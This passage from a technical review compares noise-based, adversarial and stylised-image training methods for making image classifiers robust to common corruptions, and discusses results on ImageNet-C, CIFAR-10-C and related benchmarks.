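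Correlated noise does more harm than independent noise of the same length. Averaging a 3-by-3 block of pixels reduces independent noise to a third of its strength, but doesn't reduce noise that is the same across the block. In terms of spatial frequency, correlated noise can put more of its energy into coarser patterns, where most of the photograph's energy lies. To keep the training loss and accuracy similar to those of ANT1x1, Rusak and colleagues lowered $\varepsilon$ from 135 to 70, which reduced the noise's energy to about 27% of its former value.

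ANT3x3 scores 50.4% on the full benchmark and 47.0% on the non-noise corruptions, slightly below ANT1x1 on both. But its accuracy on snow is 39%, compared with 36% for ANT1x1, 35% for Gaussian training and 33% for the ordinary network. Rusak and colleagues attribute this improvement to the learned flecks looking like snow. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that training helps most with corruptions that a network represents similarly to the distortions it was trained on.

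Accuracy improves on snow but drops on the four blurs, where it averages 40.0%, compared with 41.8% for ANT1x1 and 42.5% for Gaussian training at $\sigma=0.5$. The correlation in the noise may not be the cause, because the noise is also much weaker, and weaker Gaussian noise also helped less with blur. Changing only the kernel size or only the length of the noise would separate the two effects, but it would also make the training task harder or easier.

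### Does ANT3x3 train on the test noise?

Rusak and colleagues use brackets to mark scores from models trained on a test corruption. They bracket the full ImageNet-C score of ANT1x1 and acknowledge that its noise can sometimes be close to the benchmark's noises. They leave the 50.4% of ANT3x3 unbracketed because they consider correlated noise different enough from the benchmark's noises.

Kireev and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the skip connection feeds Gaussian noise straight to the output and that replay brings back the noise of earlier generators. The classifier therefore still trains on some Gaussian noise, so ANT partly overlaps with the test corruptions. They say this in their appendix, but in the main text they name Gaussian training as the only overlapping method in their comparison.

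The skip connection makes a Gaussian component likely but doesn't guarantee one. The other layers can learn to cancel $z$, since $-z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. They can also produce outputs so large that the rescaling reduces the share of $z$ to almost nothing. One could estimate how much independent Gaussian noise remains by measuring how strongly the output correlates with the random input at the same pixel. The first generator starts out producing Gaussian noise, so if the researchers saved its early states, replay would keep returning that noise to the classifier throughout training.

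The scores are compatible with the objection. ANT3x3 reaches 65% on Gaussian noise, the same as ANT1x1 and ten points more than the speckle-trained network, so its generators prepared the classifier for independent noise about as well as direct training would have. The result could also reflect real transfer from correlated to independent noise, and the benchmark scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

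ANT3x3 beats AugMix across all corruptions, at 50.4% to 48.3%, but trails it on the non-noise corruptions, at 47.0% to 50.4%, where it is also no better than plain Gaussian training. Which comparison should decide the ranking depends on whether ANT3x3 counts as having seen the test noises during training. The objection of Kireev and colleagues seems sound enough to put the full score in brackets.

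ANT does more than repeat Gaussian training. The network trained on learned noise also gained 3.8 points on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions are unlike those of ImageNet-C. But the Gaussian comparison there used noise only in patches, so even this result does not show how much better learned noise is than Gaussian noise over the whole image.

### Other networks and datasets

ANT1x1 also works on DenseNet-121, a network with about 8 million parameters. Rusak and colleagues found that it raised the network's ImageNet-C accuracy from 42.1% to 50.3% and barely changed its clean accuracy (74.4% before, 74.3% after). Accuracy on the non-noise corruptions rose by 2.8 points, about half of ResNet-50's 5.4-point gain. Nearly three quarters of DenseNet-121's total gain therefore came from the three noise corruptions. Rusak and colleagues list no results for a DenseNet-121 trained on Gaussian noise,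 so the experiment does not show whether ANT beats simpler noise on this network.

On the handwritten digits of MNIST-C, learned noise has no advantage over Gaussian noise. ANT1x1 and Gaussian training both reach 92.4% accuracy, and their rounded scores are identical on 12 of the 15 corruptions. ANT is two points better on images reduced to their edges, two points worse on stripes and one point worse on shifted digits. The best noise length found was $\varepsilon=10$, a typical strength of about 0.36 per pixel, which is almost the same as on ImageNet (0.35). One reason for the tie is that Gaussian training already reaches 99% accuracy on the two noise corruptions, which leaves ANT little room to improve in the group where it had its main advantage on ImageNet.

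Kireev and colleagues independently tested ANT3x3 with an 18-layer network on ImageNet-100. It did much better than the ordinary network, and its lead over training with Gaussian noise on half the images grew with the severity of the corruption.

| ImageNet-100 network | Clean (%) | Severity 1 (%) | 2 (%) | 3 (%) | 4 (%) | 5 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6 | 70.9 | 58.7 | 47.3 | 35.2 | 25.4 | 47.5 |
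| Half-noisy Gaussian | 83.8 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 56.9 | 45.7 | 34.8 | 55.2 |
| ANT3x3 | 85.9 | 74.2 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 57.7 |

The comparison confirms that ANT works outside the group that invented it, but it probably overstates ANT's advantage over Gaussian training. Kireev and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network for ANT, as in the original recipe, but trained the Gaussian network from random weights. Rusak and colleagues had found that fine-tuning works better than training from scratch for Gaussian noise too. Some of the 2.5-point lead, and of the 2.1-point lead on clean images, may therefore come from starting with a pretrained network. In the original experiments, where both networks were fine-tuned, ANT3x3 led Gaussian training by only one point.

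ANT3x3 also had a smaller calibration error on corrupted images, 5.1% against 6.1% for the Gaussian-trained network and 10.0% for the standard one. After temperature rescaling, which divides a network's outputs by a single constant to make its confidence more realistic, both noise-trained networks had an error of 4.5%, compared with 6.4% for the standard network.

The ANT3x3 network, trained on learned noise, scored about the same as the standard network on naturally difficult photographs (5.6% against 5.9% on ImageNet-A) and on artworks (33.3% against 33.2% on ImageNet-R). It did better on stylised photographs, scoring 20.8%, compared with 16.6% for the standard network and 18.9% for the Gaussian-trained one.

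## Random noise compared with adversarial training

A noise generator creates noise without using the image to which it will be added. Adversarial training instead searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the classifier's loss. This makes networks more resistant to deliberate attacks, but researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether it also helps with common corruptions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how large a change they allow during training.

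### Three objectives

Gaussian training minimises the average loss over random noise, while ANT minimises it over the most harmful noise distribution that the generator can find for all images together. Adversarial training moves the maximum inside the average over images, so each image gets its own worst perturbation. Leaving out clipping, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

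The radius $\varepsilon$ limits the perturbation's Euclidean length in the $\ell_2$ version and the change to any single colour value in the $\ell_\infty$ version.

At equal length, a perturbation computed for one image does at least as much harm as the average draw from any noise distribution. But the lengths used in training are very different. Rusak and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on noise of length 135, while Kireev and colleagues tried $\ell_2$ radii of at most 0.2 for adversarial training on ImageNet-100.

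Some objectives fall between random noise and adversarial training. Universal adversarial training looks for one fixed perturbation that fools the network on as many images as possible. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes probabilistic robustness, which requires a network to withstand most, rather than all, perturbations of a given size and takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

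Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves $\delta$ a short way in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed region. For small radii, a single step works about as well. Kireev and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with single-step perturbations in 1.3 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary training.

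### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Random noise and adversarial perturbations look like separate problems, but *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* connects them with a geometric argument. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane at distance $d$ from a clean image, and let $u$ be the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. Gaussian noise $\delta$ causes an error only if it carries the image at least $d$ in that direction, so only if $u\cdot\delta>d$. However many colour values the image has, $u\cdot\delta$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The error rate $\mu$ in noise is therefore

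$$\mu=\mathbb{P}(u\cdot\delta>d)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$.

If noise at $\sigma=0.1$ causes an error on a CIFAR-10 image 1% of the time, the nearest error is at distance 0.23, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx-2.33$. The noise has a length of about 5.54, so an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change only 1/24 as long. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million would only about double the distance, to 0.48.

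Real networks don't have flat boundaries. To see how much this matters, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicted. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

The formula can still be wrong for a particular image. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at $\sigma=0.08$. The formula puts the nearest image with that label at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at the label found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim at any label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance the formula gives for "miniature poodle".

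A theorem gives a limit for boundaries of any shape, although it applies to the noisy images and not to the clean one. Let $E$ be the set of images that the network gets wrong, and $\mu$ the probability that noise around an image lands in $E$. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the probability that a noisy copy lies within distance $r$ of $E$ is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+r/\sigma\big).$$

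Setting $r=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ makes this $\Phi(0)=\tfrac12$. For any network with a 1% error rate at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit, so they could hardly have become more resistant to attacks on noisy images without making fewer errors under random noise.

There is no such guarantee for clean images, and handwritten digits are a counterexample. An MNIST network trained to resist small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations scored 78.2% in Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.3$, while an ordinary network scored 96.9%. With pepper noise, which turns pixels black, the scores were 27.5% and 81.4%. This is probably because the adversarially trained network had learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes small changes, but if the threshold is 0.5, Gaussian noise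 at $\sigma=0.3$ still pushes about 5% of pure black or white pixels across it.

The connection is also a useful check on claims of adversarial robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only made errors harder for gradient-based attacks to find, and none improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

### Results with published robust networks

If the geometry were the whole story, adversarial training should help with noise and perhaps with other corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10-C. They compared an ordinary wide residual network with a published one trained at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, or eight brightness steps. Corruption accuracy rose from 76.3% to 80.9%, nearly the same as the 81.2% they obtained with Gaussian noise at random levels up to 0.1. Adversarial training did better on all five blurs in their test and worse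 on the noises. (Their average includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur, and leaves out Gaussian noise and frost.)

Both kinds of training lowered accuracy on fog and contrast. At the strongest contrast setting, the ordinary network scored 85.7%, the adversarially trained one 55.3% and the noise-trained one 19.4%.

Rusak and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet-C, where they tested three published networks.

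| Network | All 15 corruptions (%) | 12 non-noise (%) | Fog (%) | Contrast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 39.2 | 42.3 | 45.8 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 29.1 | 32.0 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 45.0 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 42.8 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 35.0 | 35.9 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| AlexNet, ordinary | 21.1 | 23.9 | 18.1 | 14.7 |
| AlexNet, universal adversarial | 22.2 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 |

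Fog and contrast account for nearly half of the ResNet-50's loss in accuracy. On the other 13 corruptions, its average accuracy falls by about six points, from 38.7% to 32.5%. It gains almost nine points on pixelation, four on frosted glass and three on JPEG compression, which are among the corruptions that Gaussian training helps most. But it loses accuracy on all three types of noise, which is unexpected given the flat-boundary argument.

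A large part of the loss comes from lower accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 labels only 60.5% of them correctly, about 15 points below the ordinary network. Its accuracy falls by 31 points between clean and corrupted images, compared with 37 for the ordinary network. It still makes more errors on both clean and corrupted images, but the smaller drop suggests that a training method that reduces clean accuracy less might do better.

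### A smaller radius

Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier tests used published robust networks without adjusting the perturbation radius for corruptions. They trained an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network at many radii. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.8% with the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, slightly worse than with ordinary training, and 82.7% with a radius of 1/255.

The next table gives the results for $\ell_2$ training, with group averages calculated from the scores for each corruption. The paper describes 0.5 as a widely used radius in work on $\ell_2$ attacks.

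| $\ell_2$ radius | 3 noises (%) | 12 non-noise (%) | Fog (%) | Contrast (%) | All 15 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 52.9 | 80.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 74.6 |
| 0.01 | 63.0 | 81.8 | 86.7 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| 0.05 | 74.7 | 83.7 | 80.8 | 65.9 | 81.9 |
| 0.1 | 81.6 | 83.8 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 83.4 |
| 0.2 | 83.4 | 82.8 | 71.5 | 59.3 | 82.9 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 78.5 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 77.7 | 72.7 | 54.1 | 44.0 | 73.7 |

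A radius of 0.1, spread over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts a typical colour value by only about half of one brightness step. Training at this radius still raises accuracy on noise by almost 29 points and on the other corruptions by almost four. Accuracy on noise rises slightly further up to a radius of 0.2, but larger radii lose more accuracy on everything else. Accuracy on fog and contrast falls even at 0.01 and keeps falling as the radius grows.

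The best radius therefore depends on the corruption. It is zero for brightness, fog and contrast, about 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise. Kireev and colleagues say that adversarial training helps in each of the four groups, but their individual scores don't quite support this. When the corruptions are grouped as in ImageNet-C, adversarial training lowers the weather average from 86.3% to 85.8%.

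The improvement on the small network also appears on the wide residual architecture that Ford and colleagues used, where $\ell_2$ training with a tuned radius raised corruption accuracy from 75.6% to 85.5%.

On ImageNet-100 the gain is much smaller, from 47.5% to 48.4% with $\ell_2$ training and to 47.7% with $\ell_\infty$ training. The $\ell_2$ network is 0.8 points worse than the standard one at the mildest severity and 2.5 points better at the strongest. Its average gain of 0.9 points could partly be chance, since Kireev and colleagues did not repeat this training with different random starts. Still, the results show that adversarial training need not cause a ten-point loss.

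Clean accuracy probably explains much of the contrast with the ImageNet networks. The $\ell_2$ network on ImageNet-100 labelled 86.3% of clean images correctly, almost the same as the standard network's 86.6%. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100. Its clean accuracy was 79.0% after ordinary training, 79.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 69.9% at a radius of 3. These results are for clean images only, but they fit Kireev and colleagues' account, in which a large radius lowers clean accuracy and therefore corruption accuracy.

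Other recent work on adversarial training and corruptions compares adversarially trained networks only with each other. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports a gain of 0.57 points on CIFAR-10-C over the next best adversarially trained network. This result does not show whether either network resists corruptions better than a normally trained one.

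### Why a tiny perturbation helps, and why it avoids σ-overfitting

The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has an average length of 5.34, more than 50 times the best training radius. Training at such a short distance can still help, as the flat-boundary formula shows. If the boundary is 0.1 from the image, noise at $\sigma=0.1$ causes an error $\Phi(-1)\approx16\%$ of the time. Moving the boundary to 0.2 lowers this to about 2%. Random noise of total length 0.1 would hardly test the boundary, because it would typically move the image only 0.0018 towards it.

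This argument covers random noise. It says nothing direct about blur or pixelation, where adversarial training also helps, and the reason for those gains is less clear. One candidate is the flattening effect discussed earlier. For a small $\ell_2$ radius, the worst loss is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_2,$$

so adversarial training also penalises a steep loss. But the explicit gradient penalty that Kireev and colleagues tested reached only 78.3%, against 83.4% for adversarial training, so the first-order term alone is not enough.

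Adversarial training also avoids σ-overfitting. Gaussian training controls the loss only on a thin shell around each image. The adversarial objective uses the maximum loss over the whole ball, including the clean image at its centre, so if that maximum is low, the loss is low everywhere in the ball.

In practice a one-step attack tests only one point on the ball's surface, but over such a short distance the loss is probably close to linear, so it should be lower inside the ball than at that point. The measured loss curves are consistent with this, since the adversarially trained networks showed no dip at a particular noise level on either dataset. The short distance may matter as much as maximizing the loss. Kireev and colleagues suggest that Gaussian training overfits because its perturbations are so long, and no experiment here separates the two causes.

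Clean images in the batch matter less for adversarial training than for Gaussian training. On CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training did about as well with 100% adversarial images as with 75%, and worse with 50% or 25%. Gaussian training gained 4.5 points when half the batch was clean.

### Scores against half-clean Gaussian training

Half-clean Gaussian training has the higher corruption accuracy on both datasets.

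| Dataset and training | Clean (%) | All 15 corruptions (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ adversarial | 93.6 | 83.4 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, half-noisy Gaussian | 93.2 | 85.0 | 9.1 |
| ImageNet-100, $\ell_2$ adversarial | 86.3 | 48.4 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet-100, half-noisy Gaussian | 83.8 | 55.2 | 6.1 |

But Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, and on CIFAR-10 this overlap accounts for the entire difference. On the 12 non-noise corruptions, adversarial training averages 83.8% accuracy and Gaussian training 83.9%. On the three noise corruptions, adversarial training averages 81.6% and Gaussian training 89.8%.

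Kireev and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can do almost as well as training directly on a test corruption. That is a fair conclusion for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet-100, where adversarial training is 6.8 points behind Gaussian training. The overlap between training and test noise may explain much of this gap too, since a 34-point lead on the three noise corruptions alone would produce it. A rough estimate suggests that Gaussian training still has some advantage on the other corruptions. If noise accounts for 61% of the Gaussian gain, as it did for ResNet-50 on full ImageNet, the Gaussian network gained nearly four points on the other corruptions. Adversarial training could have gained only slightly more than one point on them, unless it made the network worse on noise.

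AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, mixes clean and adversarial images but gives each kind its own batch-normalisation layers. After training, it uses only the layers for clean images. On CIFAR-10-C it scores 82.9%, no better overall than $\ell_2$ training, but it scores 88.2% on fog, almost the same as the standard network. The loss on fog is therefore avoidable when training on adversarial images. AdvProp averages about 84.8% on the non-noise corruptions, a point higher than half-clean Gaussian training.

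Kireev and colleagues developed relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which perturbs several hidden layers as well as the image. The idea comes from LPIPS, which measures how similar two images look by comparing a network's internal activations. RLAT scores 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on ImageNet-100, with a modest increase in training time. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of its advantage over $\ell_2$ training comes from the noise corruptions.

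### Noise-trained networks under attack

The geometric argument also works in reverse. If a network makes fewer errors on noisy images, its nearest errors should be farther from the clean image. Rusak and colleagues attacked their noise-trained networks with perturbations computed for each image, using an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.12 and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.001.

| ResNet-50 | Clean (%) | Under $\ell_2$ attack (%) | Under $\ell_\infty$ attack (%) |
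|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma=0.5$ | 75.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| ANT | 75.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial training | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Noise training improves accuracy against these attacks by eight to ten points without any loss on clean images, but the attacks are extremely weak. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, and the standard $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is 31 times as large. Even so, the $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the Gaussian-trained network's accuracy from 75.3% to 28.1%, while the adversarially trained one loses only two points, so noise training is not a reliable defence against attackers.

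ANT is hardly better than Gaussian training here, although it withstands almost twice as much random noise before it fails. On ImageNet, at least, resistance to strong noise and distance to the nearest error don't increase together as closely as the formula implies. One reason may be that the formula describes low error rates. With a single flat boundary, the error rate could never exceed 50%, but the scaling test of Rusak and colleagues measures how much noise makes a network fail outright.

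The benefit can be much larger in a simpler setting. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial classification task with a known true boundary between categories and near-unlimited training data. Restricting attacks to images that the task could produce removed 90% of adversarial errors. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, and the remaining errors were mostly near the true boundary, where the images are also hard for people. The gains on ImageNet may be so much smaller because natural photographs have no known boundary and the supply of training data is limited.

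Preble and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training protects against attacks better than injecting noise into a network's layers. Reducing the share of adversarial images in training weakened the protection. Among the injected noises, unstructured noise worked better against weak attacks. Against strong attacks, noise that mimicked the effects of a real corruption protected better than Gaussian noise added to the training images.

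## Other noise shapes and combinations with other augmentations

Gaussian training adds one kind of noise to a whole image and trains the network to predict the original label. Researchers have varied which pixels receive noise, how the noise is distributed, and what the network has to output for a noisy image. They have also combined noise with other augmentations, and the best recent scores on the CIFAR benchmarks come from such combinations.

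### Noise in part of the image

Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, wanted the robustness that noise gives without the loss of clean accuracy. Their method, Patch Gaussian, alters each training image in four steps:

1. Pick a random pixel as the centre of a square patch of width $W$, and cut off any part of the patch outside the image.
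2. Draw a noise level between 0 and a maximum.
3. Add Gaussian noise of that level inside the patch and clip the result.
4. Leave the rest of the image unchanged.

Very strong noise erases the image inside the patch, so the method then resembles Cutout, which covers a random square with a plain colour. A very wide patch turns it into ordinary Gaussian training. The maximum noise level was 1.0. For ResNet-50, the patch width varied at random up to 250 pixels, which by calculation covers about a quarter of a 224-pixel image on average. For the much deeper ResNet-200, the selected width was 350 pixels, which covers about 90% of the image and is therefore close to adding noise everywhere.

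| Network and training | Clean (%) | mCE (%) | mCE without noise corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, whole-image noise | 75.6 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, patch noise | 76.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| ResNet-200, ordinary | 78.6 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-200, whole-image noise | 78.7 | 65.8 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-200, patch noise | 78.7 | 60.4 | 63.4 |

When the ResNet-50 results are converted with AlexNet's error rates, corruption accuracy rises from about 40.3% to 43.6% overall and from about 41.5% to 43.7% on the non-noise corruptions. Half-clean Gaussian training at $\sigma=0.5$ reaches 49.4% overall and 47.1% on the non-noise corruptions, with almost the same clean accuracy (75.9%).

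Whole-image noise looks weak in the table because of how Lopes and colleagues chose its strength. They wanted at least 76.0% clean accuracy from ResNet-50, and when no network of a given type reached it, they took the one with the highest clean accuracy. This limited whole-image noise to levels up to 0.1, a tenth of the maximum used inside the patches. Leaving half the images clean addresses the same problem as leaving part of each image clean, and these scores suggest it works better. The comparison isn't exact, because Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network, while Lopes's group trained from random weights.

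Patch noise seems to avoid the usual loss on fog. Lopes and colleagues' patch-trained network scored only about two points higher on fog than their ordinary network, and about three points higher on contrast. Rusak and colleagues list the patch-trained network at 54% on fog, eight points above their own ordinary ResNet-50, but that gap is larger because their ResNet-50 scored lower than the ordinary network of Lopes and colleagues, which reached about 52%. When Lopes and colleagues filtered test images to keep only fine detail, the patch-trained network recognised them about as well as an ordinary one, while a network trained with strong whole-image noise did worse. This fits the idea that noise training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast partly by making a network stop using fine detail.

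Patch noise also improved object detection, raising a detector's average precision on the COCO dataset from 33.2 to 34.2, while whole-image noise lowered it to 29.3. On noisy images, detectors trained with either kind of noise reached 26.1, compared with 11.6 for ordinary training.

### Noise with other distributions

Euclidean length is only one way to measure the size of a perturbation. The $p$-norm of noise $\delta$ on $d$ colour values is

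$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=2$ this is the Euclidean length, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest change to any single value. (For $p$ below 1 it isn't strictly a norm, but the formula still works.) Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions*, trained networks on noise drawn evenly from all perturbations whose $p$-norm is at most $\varepsilon$. They draw a sample like this:

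1. For each colour value, draw $g_i$ from a gamma distribution with shape $1/p$ and scale 1, and give $g_i^{1/p}$ a random sign.
2. Divide the resulting vector by its $p$-norm, so that its size is 1.
3. Multiply it by $\varepsilon w^{1/d}$, where $w$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

The last step can place samples anywhere in the allowed region, but almost all of them land near its boundary. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so $w^{1/d}$ exceeds 0.999 about 95% of the time. This noise therefore lies in a thin shell, as Gaussian noise does.

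The first step produces numbers with a density proportional to $e^{-|a|^p}$, so $p$ determines the shape of the noise. At $p=2$ the noise is practically Gaussian with $\sigma=\varepsilon/\sqrt d$. At $p=0.5$ most values hardly change and a few change a lot. At $p=50$ the noise is close to uniform. For $p=0$ the group instead sets a share of the values to 0 or 1, which is impulse noise.

The next table compares four of these shapes on CIFAR-100. The typical change (root mean square, ignoring clipping) and the noise column are calculated from the published settings and scores. The errors are plain averages over the 15 usual corruptions and the four extra ones.

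| DenseNet trained on | Typical change | Clean error (%) | 4 noises, error (%) | 15 others, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 23.2 | 70.6 | 46.2 |
| $p=0.5$ | 0.044 | 26.4 | 39.2 | 44.2 |
| $p=1$ | 0.046 | 29.1 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| $p=2$ | 0.045 | 29.0 | 46.1 | 46.4 |
| $p=50$ | 0.042 | 29.0 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| Mixture of $p=0$, 2 and $\infty$ | varies | 26.0 | 30.2 | 41.8 |

The four single shapes have nearly the same overall strength, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of shape. Noise concentrated in a few values works best on every measure, perhaps because it leaves more of the image intact. Similarly, ANT improved on Gaussian noise only when its generator could make non-Gaussian noise.

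The mixture, which picks one of the three norms and one of ten strengths at random for each small group of images, does better still. It varies strength as well as shape, and a network trained at a single strength can overfit to it. The improvement therefore may not come from the variety of shapes, to which Siedel and colleagues attribute it. A fairer control would use one shape at ten strengths. A mixture with all nine norms did no better than the one with three (41.9% error on the non-noise corruptions), which suggests that additional shapes contribute little.

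The benefit was much smaller on TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel images in 200 categories. The three-norm mixture lowered the error on non-noise corruptions by an average of 0.7 points across three architectures. The four single shapes in the same comparison left this average error unchanged or raised it by up to 2.2 points.

Robustness transferred well between all norms above zero. Siedel and colleagues suggest this is because noise drawn from one norm often also lies within the allowed region of a similar norm. Impulse noise was the exception. Training on it protected mainly against impulse noise, and training on other noise did not protect well against it. This may be partly because the impulse noise in the test was stronger. It replaced up to 12% of values on CIFAR and 30% on TinyImageNet, which changes the image much more than the other training noises do.

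The same work shows that ordinary networks are sensitive to noise people can barely see. The DenseNet made 12% more errors on a set of nearly invisible perturbations than on clean images for CIFAR-100, and 17% more for CIFAR-10. Training on almost any of the noises removed this effect.

### Asking for the same output

Stability training, which *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) introduced, changes the loss instead of the noise. The network sees a clean image $x$ and a noisy copy $x'$ together. It has to label the clean image correctly and give the noisy one the same output. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, use the loss

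$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to category $k$ and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. That term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two outputs agree. The label enters only through the clean image, so an unreadable noisy copy never forces the network to guess a label from noise. The price is memory, because the network has to process both copies at once.

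For small Gaussian noise, by a Taylor expansion, the second term averages roughly $\alpha$ times the gradient penalty that ordinary noise training adds to the cross-entropy loss. The change should therefore matter mainly when the noise is strong.

Laermann and colleagues compared ordinary training on noisy images with stability training, using full-size photographs from 200 ImageNet categories. They trained an 18-layer network on clean images, then trained it for ten more epochs with each method at four noise levels between 0.01 and 1. With noise in every image, ordinary training beat stability training near the test noise level they considered realistic, $\sigma=0.05$, but did worse at other levels. With badly chosen settings, it also lost a great deal of accuracy on clean images. Adding noise to only half the images reduced this loss but somewhat lowered accuracy near $\sigma=0.05$. Stability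 training was much less sensitive to its settings.

Doubling the number of epochs for ordinary training, so that both methods processed the same number of images, hardly improved its best result.

They also tested whether training on one distortion helps with others. With stability training, Gaussian noise was the best distortion to train on for every test distortion of the noise type, a group in which they include JPEG compression, shrinking and re-enlarging an image, and a simple adversarial attack. With ordinary training, it was always best to train on the test distortion itself. Ordinary training on shrunken images left a network nearly 10% below the baseline on JPEG images, while stability training did no harm. Neither method transferred from noise to rotation or cropping.

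The group did not test blur, fog or contrast or report an ImageNet-C score, so stability training is hard to compare with the half-clean recipe at $\sigma=0.5$. Their realistic noise level is also below the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

### Noise with stylised images

Training on stylised images keeps a network from relying on texture. Rusak and colleagues combined these images with learned noise by making each batch 25% clean, 30% stylised and 45% noisy. The table gives the ResNet-50 results, with group averages calculated from their rounded scores. It also includes AugMix, which blends randomly edited versions of each image.

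| Training | Clean (%) | Noise (%) | Blur (%) | Weather (%) | Digital (%) | All 15 (%) | 12 non-noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised images | 74.6 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 49.3 | 51.8 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| ANT3x3 | 76.1 | 64.3 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| ANT3x3 + stylised | 74.1 | 61.0 | 40.8 | 55.8 | 55.0 | 52.6 | 50.6 |
| Gaussian 0.5 + stylised | not given | 56.3 | 40.8 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 51.7 | 50.5 |
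| AugMix | 77.5 | 40.0 | 46.5 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

Training on noise improves robustness to noise, but most of the robustness to other corruptions comes from stylised images. Adding stylised images to ANT3x3 raises accuracy by 11 points on fog, nine on snow, eight on contrast and six on frost, but lowers it by three points on defocus blur and about three on noise. Clean accuracy falls by two points, probably in part because the share of clean images in training drops from a half to a quarter.

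The fog result is surprising because neither method alone helps much with fog. Stylised training scores 47% and ANT3x3 44%, against 46% for an ordinary network, yet together they reach 55%. Gaussian noise with stylised images reaches 57%. Noise and stylised images may complement each other, but this is uncertain because another group trained the stylised network with a different recipe, and Rusak and colleagues did not fine-tune on stylised images without noise. The benefit is also inconsistent, since ANT1x1 with stylised images scored only 49% on fog.

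Learned noise adds little over plain Gaussian noise when either is combined with stylised images. On the non-noise corruptions, Gaussian noise reaches 50.5% and ANT3x3 reaches 50.6%. The gap of about one point on the full benchmark comes from the noise corruptions. Anyone combining noise with stylised images can probably skip the noise generator.

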